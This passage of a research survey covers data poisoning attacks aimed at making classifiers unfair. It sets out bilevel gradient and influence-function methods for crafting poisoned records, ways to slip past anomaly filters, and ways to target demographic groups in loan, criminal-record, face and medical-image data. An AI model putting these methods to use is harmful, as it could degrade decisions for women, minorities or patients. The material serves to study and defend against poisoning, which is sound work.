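Yang and colleagues also tried natural contexts, using about 56,000 photographs of sixty kinds of object in settings such as autumn, grass or water. They removed every photograph with a chosen setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed one kind of object. For example, the only autumn scenes left might contain aeroplanes. They then tested whether the network mistook other objects in autumn scenes for aeroplanes. Ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly increased such mistakes in five of nine trials.

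### Why sex and age are different

Autumn is a natural feature, like sex and age, but Yang and colleagues first made it as rare as an artificial pattern. An ordinary loan file already contains many women with each outcome, so to do the same with sex, an attacker would have to delete every woman from the file and then put back ten who had defaulted.

In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. They added a third coordinate that had nothing to do with the label, and gave one training point a value of 1 on it. When every other point had a value of 0, 82.6% of 500 networks memorised the odd value, meaning that it raised their confidence in that point's label by a statistically significant amount. When the other points varied at random along the third coordinate, the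 figure fell by half, to 41.4%. This criterion is lenient, because a statistically significant rise in confidence can still be too small to change any prediction.

Yang and colleagues found that, in a linear model, the effect of a rare pattern jumps as soon as the share of examples containing it rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the ordinary variation along the same dimension. Sex does not meet this condition. If the attribute and the label in the worked example take the values −1 and +1, a straight line fitted to the clean records by least squares has a slope of 0. After the attacker adds 100 records, the slope is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The slope always equals the poisoned share of the training set, so it rises gradually rather than jumping.

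An attacker can sometimes compensate by making one record extreme. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single record can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. They treat each record as an arrow whose direction and length depend on its features. Their proof works if the poisoned record's length r satisfies

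r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of clean records, R is a limit on their length, C is a training setting, and τ is a limit on how closely any clean record lines up with the poisoned one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). With n = 1,000 and R = C = 1, the record must be longer than 1 if τ is 0, but longer than about 100 if τ is 0.1. This is a worst-case guarantee, and much shorter records worked in their experiments. Still, the method depends on a feature that can take extreme values or that clean records don't use, and a record cannot make someone a hundred times more female than the other women in the file.

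When every record carries an attribute, whether a classifier learns to rely on it depends on how often the attribute agrees with the label and how hard the genuine rule is to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small neural network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts the label by itself. A third, spurious input agrees with the label most of the time. They proved that the network learns the spurious input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, their loss is small, so little remains to push training towards the genuine rule. If the agreement is close enough to perfect, the network ends up right on nearly all the examples where the spurious input agrees with the label and wrong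 on nearly all the others. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the genuine rule if the spurious input were absent.

That final result requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero, but in the worked example the attribute agrees with the label in only 55% of the poisoned dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule too, but does not forget the spurious one. In loan data, sex also has less of a head start over income and debt, because those features are individually useful and easy to learn.

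### Whether the classifier can read the attribute

In a table, the attribute may have its own column. In an image, the classifier has to infer it, and how accurately a model can do this is called subgroup separability. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, argued that separability decides who suffers when one group's labels are wrong. Their argument starts from an identity:

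P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x).

The probability of a label given an image is an average of the probabilities for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and someone relabels a quarter of the diseased patients in group 1 as healthy. An image with a true disease probability of p is now labelled diseased with probability 0.75p in group 1 and p in group 0. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn these two values. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will miss patients in group 1 whose true probability is between 0.50 and 0.67. A model that can't tell the groups apart will learn the average, 0.875p, for everyone. It will miss patients in both groups whose true probability is between 0.50 and 0.57, so fairness measures will show no gap between the groups.

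Jones and colleagues tested this on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, mislabelling 25% of one group's positives each time. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all twenty on unaltered labels. The last column of the table below follows from the group sizes and disease rates in the study.

| Dataset and attribute | Type of image | Separability (AUC) | Altered labels as a share of all images |
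|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, sex | Retina | 0.64 | 3.1% |
| HAM10000, sex | Skin | 0.72 | 1.3% |
| HAM10000, age | Skin | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| PAPILA, age | Retina | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Skin | 0.89 | 0.8% |
| CheXpert, age | Chest X-ray | 0.92 | 14.3% |
| MIMIC, age | Chest X-ray | 0.93 | 12.2% |
| CheXpert, race | Chest X-ray | 0.94 | 5.0% |
| MIMIC, race | Chest X-ray | 0.95 | 3.5% |
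| CheXpert, sex | Chest X-ray | 0.98 | 9.4% |
| MIMIC, sex | Chest X-ray | 0.99 | 7.8% |

Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with a separability below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed.

The figure of 0.9 is not an established threshold, because it separates the chest X-ray datasets from all the others, and the two groups also differ in other ways. The X-ray experiments generally altered a larger share of the labels. Disease is also much more common in the X-ray datasets, so the same failure lowers accuracy more there. If a model misses an extra tenth of the diseased women, accuracy for women drops by about 9 points in CheXpert but only about 1 point in HAM10000. PAPILA has just 420 images, too few to detect a modest drop reliably. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with different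 amounts of mislabelling and found much the same ordering of datasets, but the other differences between the datasets remained.

In a later study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by staying within one dataset. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms, grouping the images either by scanner manufacturer or at random into thirds. A model could identify the manufacturer perfectly (AUC 1.00) but could not identify the random groups at all (AUC 0.50). In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. They set the model's cut-off on separate validation images, once with correct labels and once with labels altered in the same way.

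| Mislabelled group | Share of images | True positive rate before | After, correct validation labels | After, altered validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When the validation labels were correct, the Fujifilm group lost 17 points and the random third lost less than one, although mislabelling the random third altered more than ten times as many labels. The number of altered labels therefore can't explain the difference. Mislabelling the Fujifilm or GE group left the true positive rates for the other manufacturers within about two points of their original values.

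The last column is more realistic for poisoning, because an attacker who tampers with data before the developer splits it will also corrupt the validation labels. Stanley and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave a 10% false positive rate. Dense images with altered labels look like false positives, so the cut-off rises to exclude them. When the altered labels were in a random third of the data, this spread the damage evenly, lowering the true positive rate to about 0.83 in all three thirds. The Hologic result shows that poisoning a very large group can also harm other groups, even when the model can identify the poisoned group, since the rates for the other two manufacturers fell by 8 or 9 points.

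The same pattern appears when a model outlines a structure in an image. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that biased outlines mainly harmed the affected group if the images revealed who belonged to it. Corrupting more labels also moved the groups further apart in the model's internal representation, so the attack itself can make an attribute easier to detect in that representation.

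### What medical images reveal

Other medical images also carry demographic information, though X-rays are unusually revealing. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, examined 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. On average, their models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66, but the results varied widely by organ. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in stomach tissue and 0.59 in the pancreas, and for race it was 0.79 in skin and 0.53 in the pancreas. An attack on one racial group through pancreas slides would probably harm everyone slightly, while an attack on one sex through stomach slides could harm only that sex.

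Some of this information might come from differences in disease, since a model could predict age from a condition that mostly affects older people. Chen and colleagues therefore trained further models on groups of cases with similar diagnoses and balanced demographics. The AUC was still 0.87 for predicting sex in stomach cases, 0.82 for age in breast cases and 0.73 for race in skin cases.

Many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on many images, and it often encodes sensitive attributes before they add any labels. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three such models on chest X-rays. A simple classifier could predict sex with an AUC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78 from the internal representation of RAD-DINO, the most revealing of the three. The AUCs for BiomedCLIP, the least revealing, were 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68. Training a model only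 to find disease doesn't prevent this. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), Mottez, Fay and colleagues predicted sex (0.93), age (0.82) and race (0.77) from the representation inside a disease classifier.

Chen and colleagues point out that a model can encode information about a sensitive attribute without using it. The training labels affect how much of this information a model encodes. Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease models and retrained only the final layer to predict the sensitive attribute. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more information about the attribute when their images revealed more about it. This relationship was not significant among models trained on the original labels.

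Sharma trained a retinal model further on PAPILA, where the patients with glaucoma are older than the healthy controls. The model came to rely more on age, even though no one had tampered with the data. Its AUC for glaucoma did not change, but among healthy eyes its glaucoma score was almost twice as strongly associated with age as before.

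## Choosing poisoned examples with gradients and influence functions

A poisoned record can have a large effect or almost none, depending on where it lies among the clean records. An attacker who can poison only a few records therefore has good reason to calculate their features instead of guessing them. This calculation is difficult because the victim retrains on the poisoned data, so the attacker has to predict the classifier that each candidate record would produce.

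### The two-level problem

Solans and colleagues set out the attacker's task for a single poisoned record. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses x to

maximise U(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ {(x, y)}, θ), and low ≤ x ≤ high.

- x stands for the features of the poisoned record, and y for its label, which the attacker fixes in advance.
- D is the clean training data. V is a separate set of clean records on which the attacker measures success.
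- θ stands for the classifier's parameters, such as the weights it gives to income and debt. θ* is the set of values that training arrives at.
- T is the training loss, which the victim minimises. U is a measure of unfairness, which the attacker maximises.
- "Low" and "high" are the smallest and largest values allowed for each feature. Solans and colleagues used the range found in the training data.

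Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the victim's minimisation is nested inside the attacker's maximisation. For a linear classifier, x affects U only through θ*. To place several records, the attacker can add them all and then improve each in turn. Finishing each record before adding the next is quicker, but a record that was well placed when added may be badly placed later.

### Replacing the disparate impact ratio

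Solans and colleagues wanted to lower the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, known as the disparate impact ratio. This ratio gives an attacker little guidance, because it changes only when someone in V crosses the decision boundary. Between crossings it is flat, so a small change in x usually has no visible effect on it. They therefore maximised a smoother quantity:

U = Σ ℓ(disadvantaged person, label +1) + λ Σ ℓ(advantaged person, label −1).

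Here ℓ is an ordinary classification loss, which grows gradually as the classifier's score moves away from the given label. In this formula, the attacker replaces the true labels, marking every disadvantaged person as positive and every advantaged person as negative, then tries to maximize the classifier's loss on these new labels. This pushes the disadvantaged group's scores down and the advantaged group's scores up. The weight λ is the number of disadvantaged people divided by the number of advantaged people, which stops the larger group from dominating the sum.

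The researchers hoped to leave accuracy largely intact, but no term in U rewards accuracy. The main protection for accuracy is the small number of poisoned records, which limits how far they can move the boundary.

### Following the gradient through training

The attack repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the classifier on the clean data plus the current poisoned record.
2. Work out how U would change if each parameter changed slightly.
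3. Work out how each parameter would change if the poisoned record moved slightly.
4. Combine the two to get the gradient, the direction in which moving the record raises U fastest, and take a small step that way.
5. If a feature has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection step.
6. Stop when a step no longer raises U by more than a small set amount.

The third step is the difficult one. When training has finished, the slope of the training loss is zero in every direction. If the poisoned record moves, the parameters must shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero, which gives

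∂θ*/∂x = −H⁻¹ ∂²T/∂θ∂x.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves around θ*. For example, if θ is a single number and the training loss is half the sum of its squared distances from the training values, training sets θ to their average. With 99 clean values and one poisoned value, H is 100 and the other derivative is −1. The formula gives 1/100, which is correct because raising one of 100 values by 1 raises their average by 0.01.

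The attack also depends on where the poisoned record starts. If a record with a positive label starts deep in the region that the classifier already labels positive, the classifier's loss on it is close to zero and almost flat, so moving the record hardly changes θ* and the attack may make no progress. Solans and colleagues recommend starting with randomly chosen genuine records and flipping their labels. These records tend to be on the wrong side of the boundary, where moving them has more effect on θ*.

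### Tests on synthetic and COMPAS data

Solans and colleagues first tried the attack on synthetic datasets of 2,000 records, each with two ordinary features and a sensitive attribute that the optimisation did not use. They varied the distance between the two groups from 0 to 9. Half of each dataset was used for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. The victim was either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, both of which separate the classes with a straight boundary. The attacker with full knowledge used the victim's own model, and the attacker with limited knowledge used logistic regression as a surrogate.

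On average over ten runs, both attacks widened the gap in positive predictions at every distance, and they did more damage when the groups were already far apart. Accuracy fell moderately. The gap grew because the poisoned classifiers gave favourable predictions to many more advantaged people who should have received unfavourable ones. Disadvantaged people who deserved a favourable prediction received one slightly more often than before.

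The second test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, with 18 features each. The label is whether police rearrested the person within two years. The attacks generally raised both the false negative rate of the disadvantaged group and the false positive rate of the advantaged group. When the attacker had full knowledge, the damage grew steadily as they added records. With limited knowledge, the damage grew similarly up to about 20% poison and then became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell enough that the victim would probably notice. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

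The researchers also used records designed against logistic regression to poison five other kinds of classifier. The unfairness carried over well to naive Bayes and both support vector machines, and less well to decision trees and random forests, which split the data at thresholds. They presented all these results as graphs, so the trends are clearer than the sizes of the effects.

### The influence attack and its covariance term

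Mehrabi and colleagues adapted an existing attack on accuracy and gave it a different measure of unfairness. Their attacker maximises

ℓ_acc + λ × (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) d(xᵢ).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second term, sᵢ is person i's sensitive attribute, s̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. N is the number of people, and the sum divided by N is the covariance between the attribute and the distance. It is large when the two groups tend to lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Earlier researchers had constrained this covariance to make classifiers fairer.

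An example with four loan applicants shows how it behaves. Income is measured in standardised units from the lender's cut-off, and district is +1 for North and −1 for South. The two men have s = 1 and the two women have s = 0, so s̄ is 0.5. The boundary at first depends only on income, and tilting it makes it depend on district too.

| Applicant | Income | District | Distance, no tilt | Distance, 10° tilt | Distance, 20° tilt |
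|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.469 | 0.624 |
| Man 2 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.300 | −0.122 | 0.060 |
| Woman 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.300 | 0.122 | −0.060 |
| Woman 2 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.300 | −0.469 | −0.624 |
| **Covariance** | | | **0** | **0.087** | **0.171** |
| **Statistical parity difference** | | | **0** | **0** | **1** |

At 10°, the covariance is ¼ × (0.5 × 0.469 − 0.5 × 0.122 − 0.5 × 0.122 + 0.5 × 0.469) = 0.087. No decision has changed yet, so the statistical parity difference is still zero, but the attacker can already tell from the covariance that this is the right way to tilt the boundary. By 20°, the classifier approves both men and refuses both women. The covariance can also be misleading, because pushing people who are already approved further from the boundary raises it without changing any loan decision.

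The weight λ sets the balance between damage to accuracy and damage to fairness. The attack behaved much like the original attack on accuracy when λ was low, and did more harm to fairness when λ was higher. The effect of λ was clearer with equal amounts of poisoned and clean data (ε = 1) than at ε = 0.1. Because the attacker maximises both terms, even a very high λ only makes accuracy irrelevant to the attack. To preserve accuracy, an attacker would have to subtract the accuracy term instead of adding it.

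To maximise this loss, the attacker picks one positive example from the advantaged group and one negative example from the disadvantaged group, then copies them until the budget runs out. With 700 positive and 300 negative clean records and ε = 0.1, the attacker uses 70 copies of the negative example and 30 of the positive one. The attacker then moves the two examples using the same inverse-Hessian calculation as Solans and colleagues, updates all the copies, retrains and repeats.

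The attacker also assumes that the victim will run an anomaly filter, which discards records that look too unlike the rest. After each step, the attacker moves both examples to the nearest point that the filter would accept. The attacker reruns the filter every time because the poison changes what looks normal. This makes each record plausible by itself, but a search for duplicates would easily find 70 identical loan applications.

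Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, German Credit and Drug Consumption, with gender as the sensitive attribute. German Credit describes people with good or bad credit, and Drug Consumption records whether people have ever used cocaine. The influence attack harmed fairness more than the other methods they compared. The original attack on accuracy greatly reduced accuracy but was not effective at harming fairness. An attack using the unfairness measure of Solans and colleagues was weaker than the one using the covariance, and usually weaker than Mehrabi and colleagues' anchoring attacks, which need no gradients.

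In that comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues put the measure of Solans and colleagues into their own procedure, so they were not quite comparing two complete attacks. Mehrabi and colleagues' attacker also calculates the loss on the test set, so the reported damage may be greater than an attacker could achieve without seeing the test data. Solans and colleagues calculated the loss on separate validation records instead.

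### Correctly labelled face images

Photographs have no column for sex that an attacker could edit, so in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (2023), Zeng, Yue and colleagues altered pixels and left every label correct. Suppose an attacker wants a smile detector to fail on smiling men. The attacker makes small changes to photographs of smiling men so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of another group, such as smiling women. A limit on the size of the changes keeps them hard to see.

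Zeng and colleagues did this in two ways. The group-wide version reduces the overall distance between the two groups' internal representations. The individual version trains an extra classifier to recognise gender from those representations, then alters each photograph until that classifier's output is close to its output for a photograph from the other group. Both versions include a penalty that keeps the original prediction correct, because making a smiling man's photograph resemble an unsmiling woman's would not help the attacker.

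The attacker also adds an equal number of unaltered photographs from the other groups, so the training set still looks balanced. But to the network, the extra smiling men resemble women, while the extra unsmiling men still look like men. This should teach the network to associate being male with not smiling, even though no labels have been changed.

The attack uses gradients but does not solve the two-level problem. It relies on the altered images to shift the boundary in the right direction, without calculating how a poisoned image will change the victim's parameters. The attacker knows the victim's network and training settings but not the test images. When the victim trains on the poisoned data, only the final part of the network changes.

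The table gives results for ResNet-18, one of the three networks tested, with 5% of the training data poisoned. CelebA and FairFace are collections of face photographs. The strongest earlier attack in each row is one of four that Chang and colleagues designed against classifiers trained to be fair.

| Task | Statistical parity difference, clean | Strongest earlier attack | Group-wide attack | Individual attack | Balanced accuracy: clean, group-wide, individual |
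|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness (CelebA) | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.526 | 0.268 | 76.1%, 64.8%, 70.4% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.152 | 0.062 | 92.0%, 89.5%, 91.5% |
| Age (CelebA) | 0.051 | 0.083 | 0.427 | 0.474 | 80.0%, 69.4%, 68.6% |
| Age (FairFace) | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.289 | 0.312 | 75.0%, 72.5%, 73.3% |

The attack had far more effect on attractiveness, a subjective label, than on smiling, which is easier to judge. The largest gaps on CelebA came with accuracy losses of about 11 points, which a careful developer would notice. On FairFace, the gap reached about 0.3 with an accuracy loss of two or three points.

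Some of the paper's figures need caution. Its equalized odds values sometimes exceed 1, which is impossible for the larger of two gaps. Nearly all the values are exactly twice the statistical parity difference, which would happen if the researchers had added the two gaps on a test set with equal numbers of each label. For one network, the text gives 0.3272 but the table gives 1.016. A later experiment used twice as many poisoned images, yet the group-wide attack produced a smaller statistical parity difference for all nine combinations of CelebA task and network.

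### How good are the attacks that gradients find?

Following a gradient improves the attack from its starting point but can miss a better attack elsewhere. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, show that this happens even when the attack targets logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. That classifier's training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training always reaches the same single lowest point. The attacker's problem is still not convex, because it multiplies the poisoned records' features by the classifier's weights, and both change at once.

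A standard solver nevertheless found damaging attacks quickly. Starting from five random points, it took less than a second on average for seven of eight datasets. With 5% poison, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset and by 1.4 points on breast cancer data. The researchers then tried to find the best possible attack and prove that nothing could beat it, but none of 128 one-hour runs succeeded. Depending on the dataset and budget, the best possible attack could raise the victim's loss 4% to 72% above the highest level they found.

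Costa and colleagues attacked accuracy rather than fairness, but the victim's training problem is the same in both cases. An experiment with a gradient attack therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and a failed attack doesn't show that the classifier is safe.

Gradient-based attacks treat features as continuous, but many columns in a loan file or a criminal record hold categories or whole numbers. Costa and colleagues point out that their poisoned records may contain impossible values, such as a fraction for a score that is always a whole number. Rounding these values may weaken the attack.

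Gradient-based methods also require a victim model whose parameters vary smoothly with the training data. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers do not meet this requirement, although poisoned records designed on a surrogate model may still work against them to some extent. Largely for this reason, Chan and Tong designed an attack that does not use gradients.

### Influence estimates in deep networks

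The inverse-Hessian calculation comes from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were added, removed or altered. For a small increase in the weight of training example z, the estimated change in the parameters is

−H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss on that example. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss on a test example estimates the effect on that example, without retraining. The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl. Deep networks have loss surfaces with many low points, so it may not hold for them.

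In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the actual results of retraining. For a very small network trained on measurements of flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 when it did not. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also made the estimates worse. Basu and colleagues linked this partly to the sharper curvature of the loss in deeper networks, where a straight-line approximation quickly becomes inaccurate.

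Later work offers several explanations. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), a small change in the data can lead training towards a different minimum, and no local estimate can predict this. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises three causes identified by Bae and colleagues. The random starting values can matter more than the data, developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the small number usually added to the Hessian to make it invertible changes the problem being solved.

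Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures used to check influence estimates. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, describes the estimates as often brittle but notes that some recent studies defend their use in deep networks.

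Poor estimates hurt an attacker less than these correlations suggest. Explaining a prediction requires ranking the training examples correctly, but an attacker only needs a direction in which the next small step improves the attack. The attacker can also retrain the model to check whether the step helped, though retraining a large network at every step takes a lot of computation. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes shortcuts such as back-gradient descent, which approximately solves the two-level problem without fully training the victim's model.

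### Exact gradients since 2025

Two papers from 2025 removed much of the uncertainty about estimating influence in deep networks. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the effect of dropping random training examples. When 1% of the data is dropped, its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the actual results, while correlations for earlier methods are often below 0.4. The predictions get worse when 20% is dropped, because the estimate is linear and the true effect is not. Attacks on fairness often use poisoning budgets of 10% or more, so an attacker who started with an excellent estimate on clean data would still need to recalculate it during the attack.

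In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) calculated the gradient exactly by working backwards through every step of training. This requires the network's state at each step, in reverse order. Storing every state takes too much memory, so their method stores a few and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For 1,000 training steps, it could keep roughly 30 states at a time and do the equivalent of four training runs. It doesn't need a convex loss or an inverse Hessian.

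Ordinary training responds so erratically to small changes in the data that exact gradients were not enough. The researchers made the response smoother by modifying the network, for example by rearranging some layers and scaling down its output. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 training examples (2.5%) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point.

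A real attacker can't redesign the victim's network, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained an unmodified network on data that included the poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage carried over, which suggests that an attacker can use the smoother network as a surrogate.

The experiment measured overall accuracy and did not compare groups of people. However, the method works with any differentiable measure of the trained model, so an attacker could use the covariance or the smoothed disparate impact loss instead. There is no longer a mathematical obstacle to a gradient attack on the fairness of a deep network, but experiments still need to measure how much poison it would require and how much it would reduce accuracy.

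### Small and old benchmarks

The evidence on fairness comes mostly from much simpler settings. In 2025, Chan and Tong still used versions of German Credit, Drug Consumption and COMPAS with 800, 1,500 and 5,771 records. Only 255 of the 800 German Credit records belong to the smaller gender group. If a researcher tests on a fifth of the data, that group has 50 to 65 people in the test set, and one changed prediction moves its rate by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Small differences between attacks on this dataset therefore mean little unless they persist across many random splits.

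Chan and Tong's 2025 comparison also leaves open how well gradient attacks perform, because it tested their method against the two anchoring attacks but not against the influence attack or the attack of Solans and colleagues. The main evidence that the influence attack is the strongest of the early methods is therefore still the 2020 experiments by Mehrabi and colleagues, in which the attacker could see the test data.

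## Choosing groups, features and examples without gradients

An attacker can't rely on gradients when the classifier is a decision tree or the data has many categorical features, as a loan file might. The attacker then needs another way to choose which group of people to target, which feature should carry the association, and which records to copy or relabel.

"Influential" means something different for groups, features and records. A group is influential, in the sense of being a good target, if a few poisoned records can change the predictions for its members without affecting those for anyone else. A feature is influential if it has a large effect on the classifier's score. A record is influential if adding it to the training data changes the classifier itself.

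### Groups defined by attributes or by clusters

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied attackers who want a classifier to fail on one group and work normally for everyone else. These attackers don't know the victim's model or training data, but they have other data from the same distribution and can add records to the training set.

FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch are two ways of choosing the group to target. FeatureMatch selects everyone with the attributes the attacker lists, such as black men or women who finished high school. ClusterMatch needs no list of attributes. The attacker trains a surrogate network and records its internal representation of each example. A standard program then sorts similar representations into clusters, usually 100, and the attacker targets one of them.

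In this label-flipping attack, the attacker takes records of group members from data the attacker already has, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training set. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of group members in the training set, so a rate of 2 for a group of 50 means 100 poisoned records. Target damage is the resulting increase in the error rate within the group, and collateral damage is the increase for everyone else.

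The table shows the average target damage for the five groups that each attack harmed most. Adult is a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs, which the researchers used to train a gender classifier.

| Dataset | Method | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FeatureMatch | 14.3% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
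| Adult | ClusterMatch | 19.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| UTKFace | FeatureMatch | 9.4% | 14.0% | 19.2% |
| UTKFace | ClusterMatch | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% |

At a rate of 1, collateral damage was small, averaging 1.4 percentage points on Adult and 0.3 on UTKFace for the five worst-hit groups. ClusterMatch did more harm when the researchers retrained every layer of the face classifier instead of only the last. About 38 poisoned photographs per group, added to 7,000 clean ones, caused 38.5 points of target damage and 2.9 points of collateral damage.

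These averages overstate what an attacker should expect from a typical group, because the researchers picked the five groups after seeing the test results. The groups were also small, so chance affects the results. For example, the FeatureMatch group with the largest drop on UTKFace lost exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which suggests that the test set contained very few of its members.

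ClusterMatch probably works better because the classifier already treats the members of a cluster alike. On CIFAR-10, clustering the raw images gave 18.7% target damage for the top five clusters, while clustering the network's last layer gave 32.7%. In a 2019 paper, Jagielski, Hand and Oprea describe an extreme case from the Adult dataset, where adding 78 records, just under 1% of the training set, cut accuracy on one cluster from 100% to 7.7%.

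ClusterMatch may produce clusters that don't correspond to any sensitive attribute. An attacker who wants to harm women needs some cluster to consist mostly of women. FeatureMatch does less damage but affects the people the attacker intends to harm. At a rate of 2, it lowered accuracy for black women with a high school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Jagielski and colleagues also compared plain label flipping, which needs no gradients, with two attacks that use them. On the face classifier with only its last layer retrained, they attacked ten groups at a rate of 1. Label flipping caused 8.4% target damage on average, a simplified gradient method 15.5%, and influence functions 38.6%. The gradient method took about 40 seconds per attack and influence functions took 5.4 hours. On the fully retrained network, label flipping caused more damage than the gradient method (23.5% against 18.2%), and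 influence functions were too slow to finish.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) compared thousands of groups using a stronger attack than label flipping. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned records that made the classifier misclassify half the group, divided by the number of clean records. All their classifiers were linear support vector machines.

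How hard a group was to attack depended first on how well a straight boundary separated the two labels. In one synthetic dataset with poor separation, even the hardest group needed only 3.5% poison. In a well-separated dataset, the poison needed ranged from about 5% to 36%.

The researchers then tested whether four properties of a group could predict its difficulty. Only one did, a difference in loss. The group's size and the clean classifier's accuracy and loss on the group did not. To calculate the difference, they generated classifiers that got at least half the group wrong, picked the one that fitted the clean data best, and measured how much worse its loss on that data was than the clean classifier's. If the difference is small, the boundary can move across the group without misclassifying many other people, so the clean records do little to prevent the move. These results held for both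 the synthetic data and 2,736 groups from Adult.

An attacker can calculate this difference, but it is hard to guess from a description of the group. Among women in clerical jobs, the difficulty was 0.07 for those listed as "not in family" and 0.02 for those listed as "unmarried". With 15,682 training records, those values correspond to about 1,100 and 310 poisoned records, respectively. The two groups were of similar size, and the clean classifier was right about everyone in both.

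For some groups, the attack was easier if many people with the same attributes already had the other label. Similarly, in the 2019 experiments, five of the six groups most vulnerable to FeatureMatch were white men with little education, whom the poisoned classifier rated as higher earners. The sixth was highly educated white women, whom it rated as lower earners. Jagielski and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack exploits bias already in the data, although six groups is a small sample. All the Adult attacks by Rose and colleagues made low earners look like high earners, so their difficulty scores may not apply to an attacker who wants a group to be refused.

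In neural networks, the size of the group seems to matter. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 label-flipping experiments on groups defined by attributes. At their highest rate for online comments, they flipped two thirds of a group's labels. Target damage averaged about 4% for the smallest groups and was 79% for a group of 5,541 comments. For groups between these sizes, the damage depended heavily on the size of the network. For 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, target damage was 2% in the smallest language model and 82% in a larger one. The researchers think that larger networks are better at memorising what is peculiar to a small group.

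These results are consistent with the formula from Chase and colleagues, in which a fixed amount of poison has more effect on a smaller group. Gupta and colleagues instead scaled the amount of poison to the group's size, so a tiny group received too few altered labels for the network to learn a general rule.

They also found that for groups making up about 3% of the training set, target damage reached 80% on Adult, 35% on online comments and 25% on face photographs. They suggest this is because Adult lists the attributes that define the group, while a network has to infer them from a photograph. That would fit the evidence on subgroup separability, but the kind of model also differed across the three datasets.

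### Proxies and feature weights

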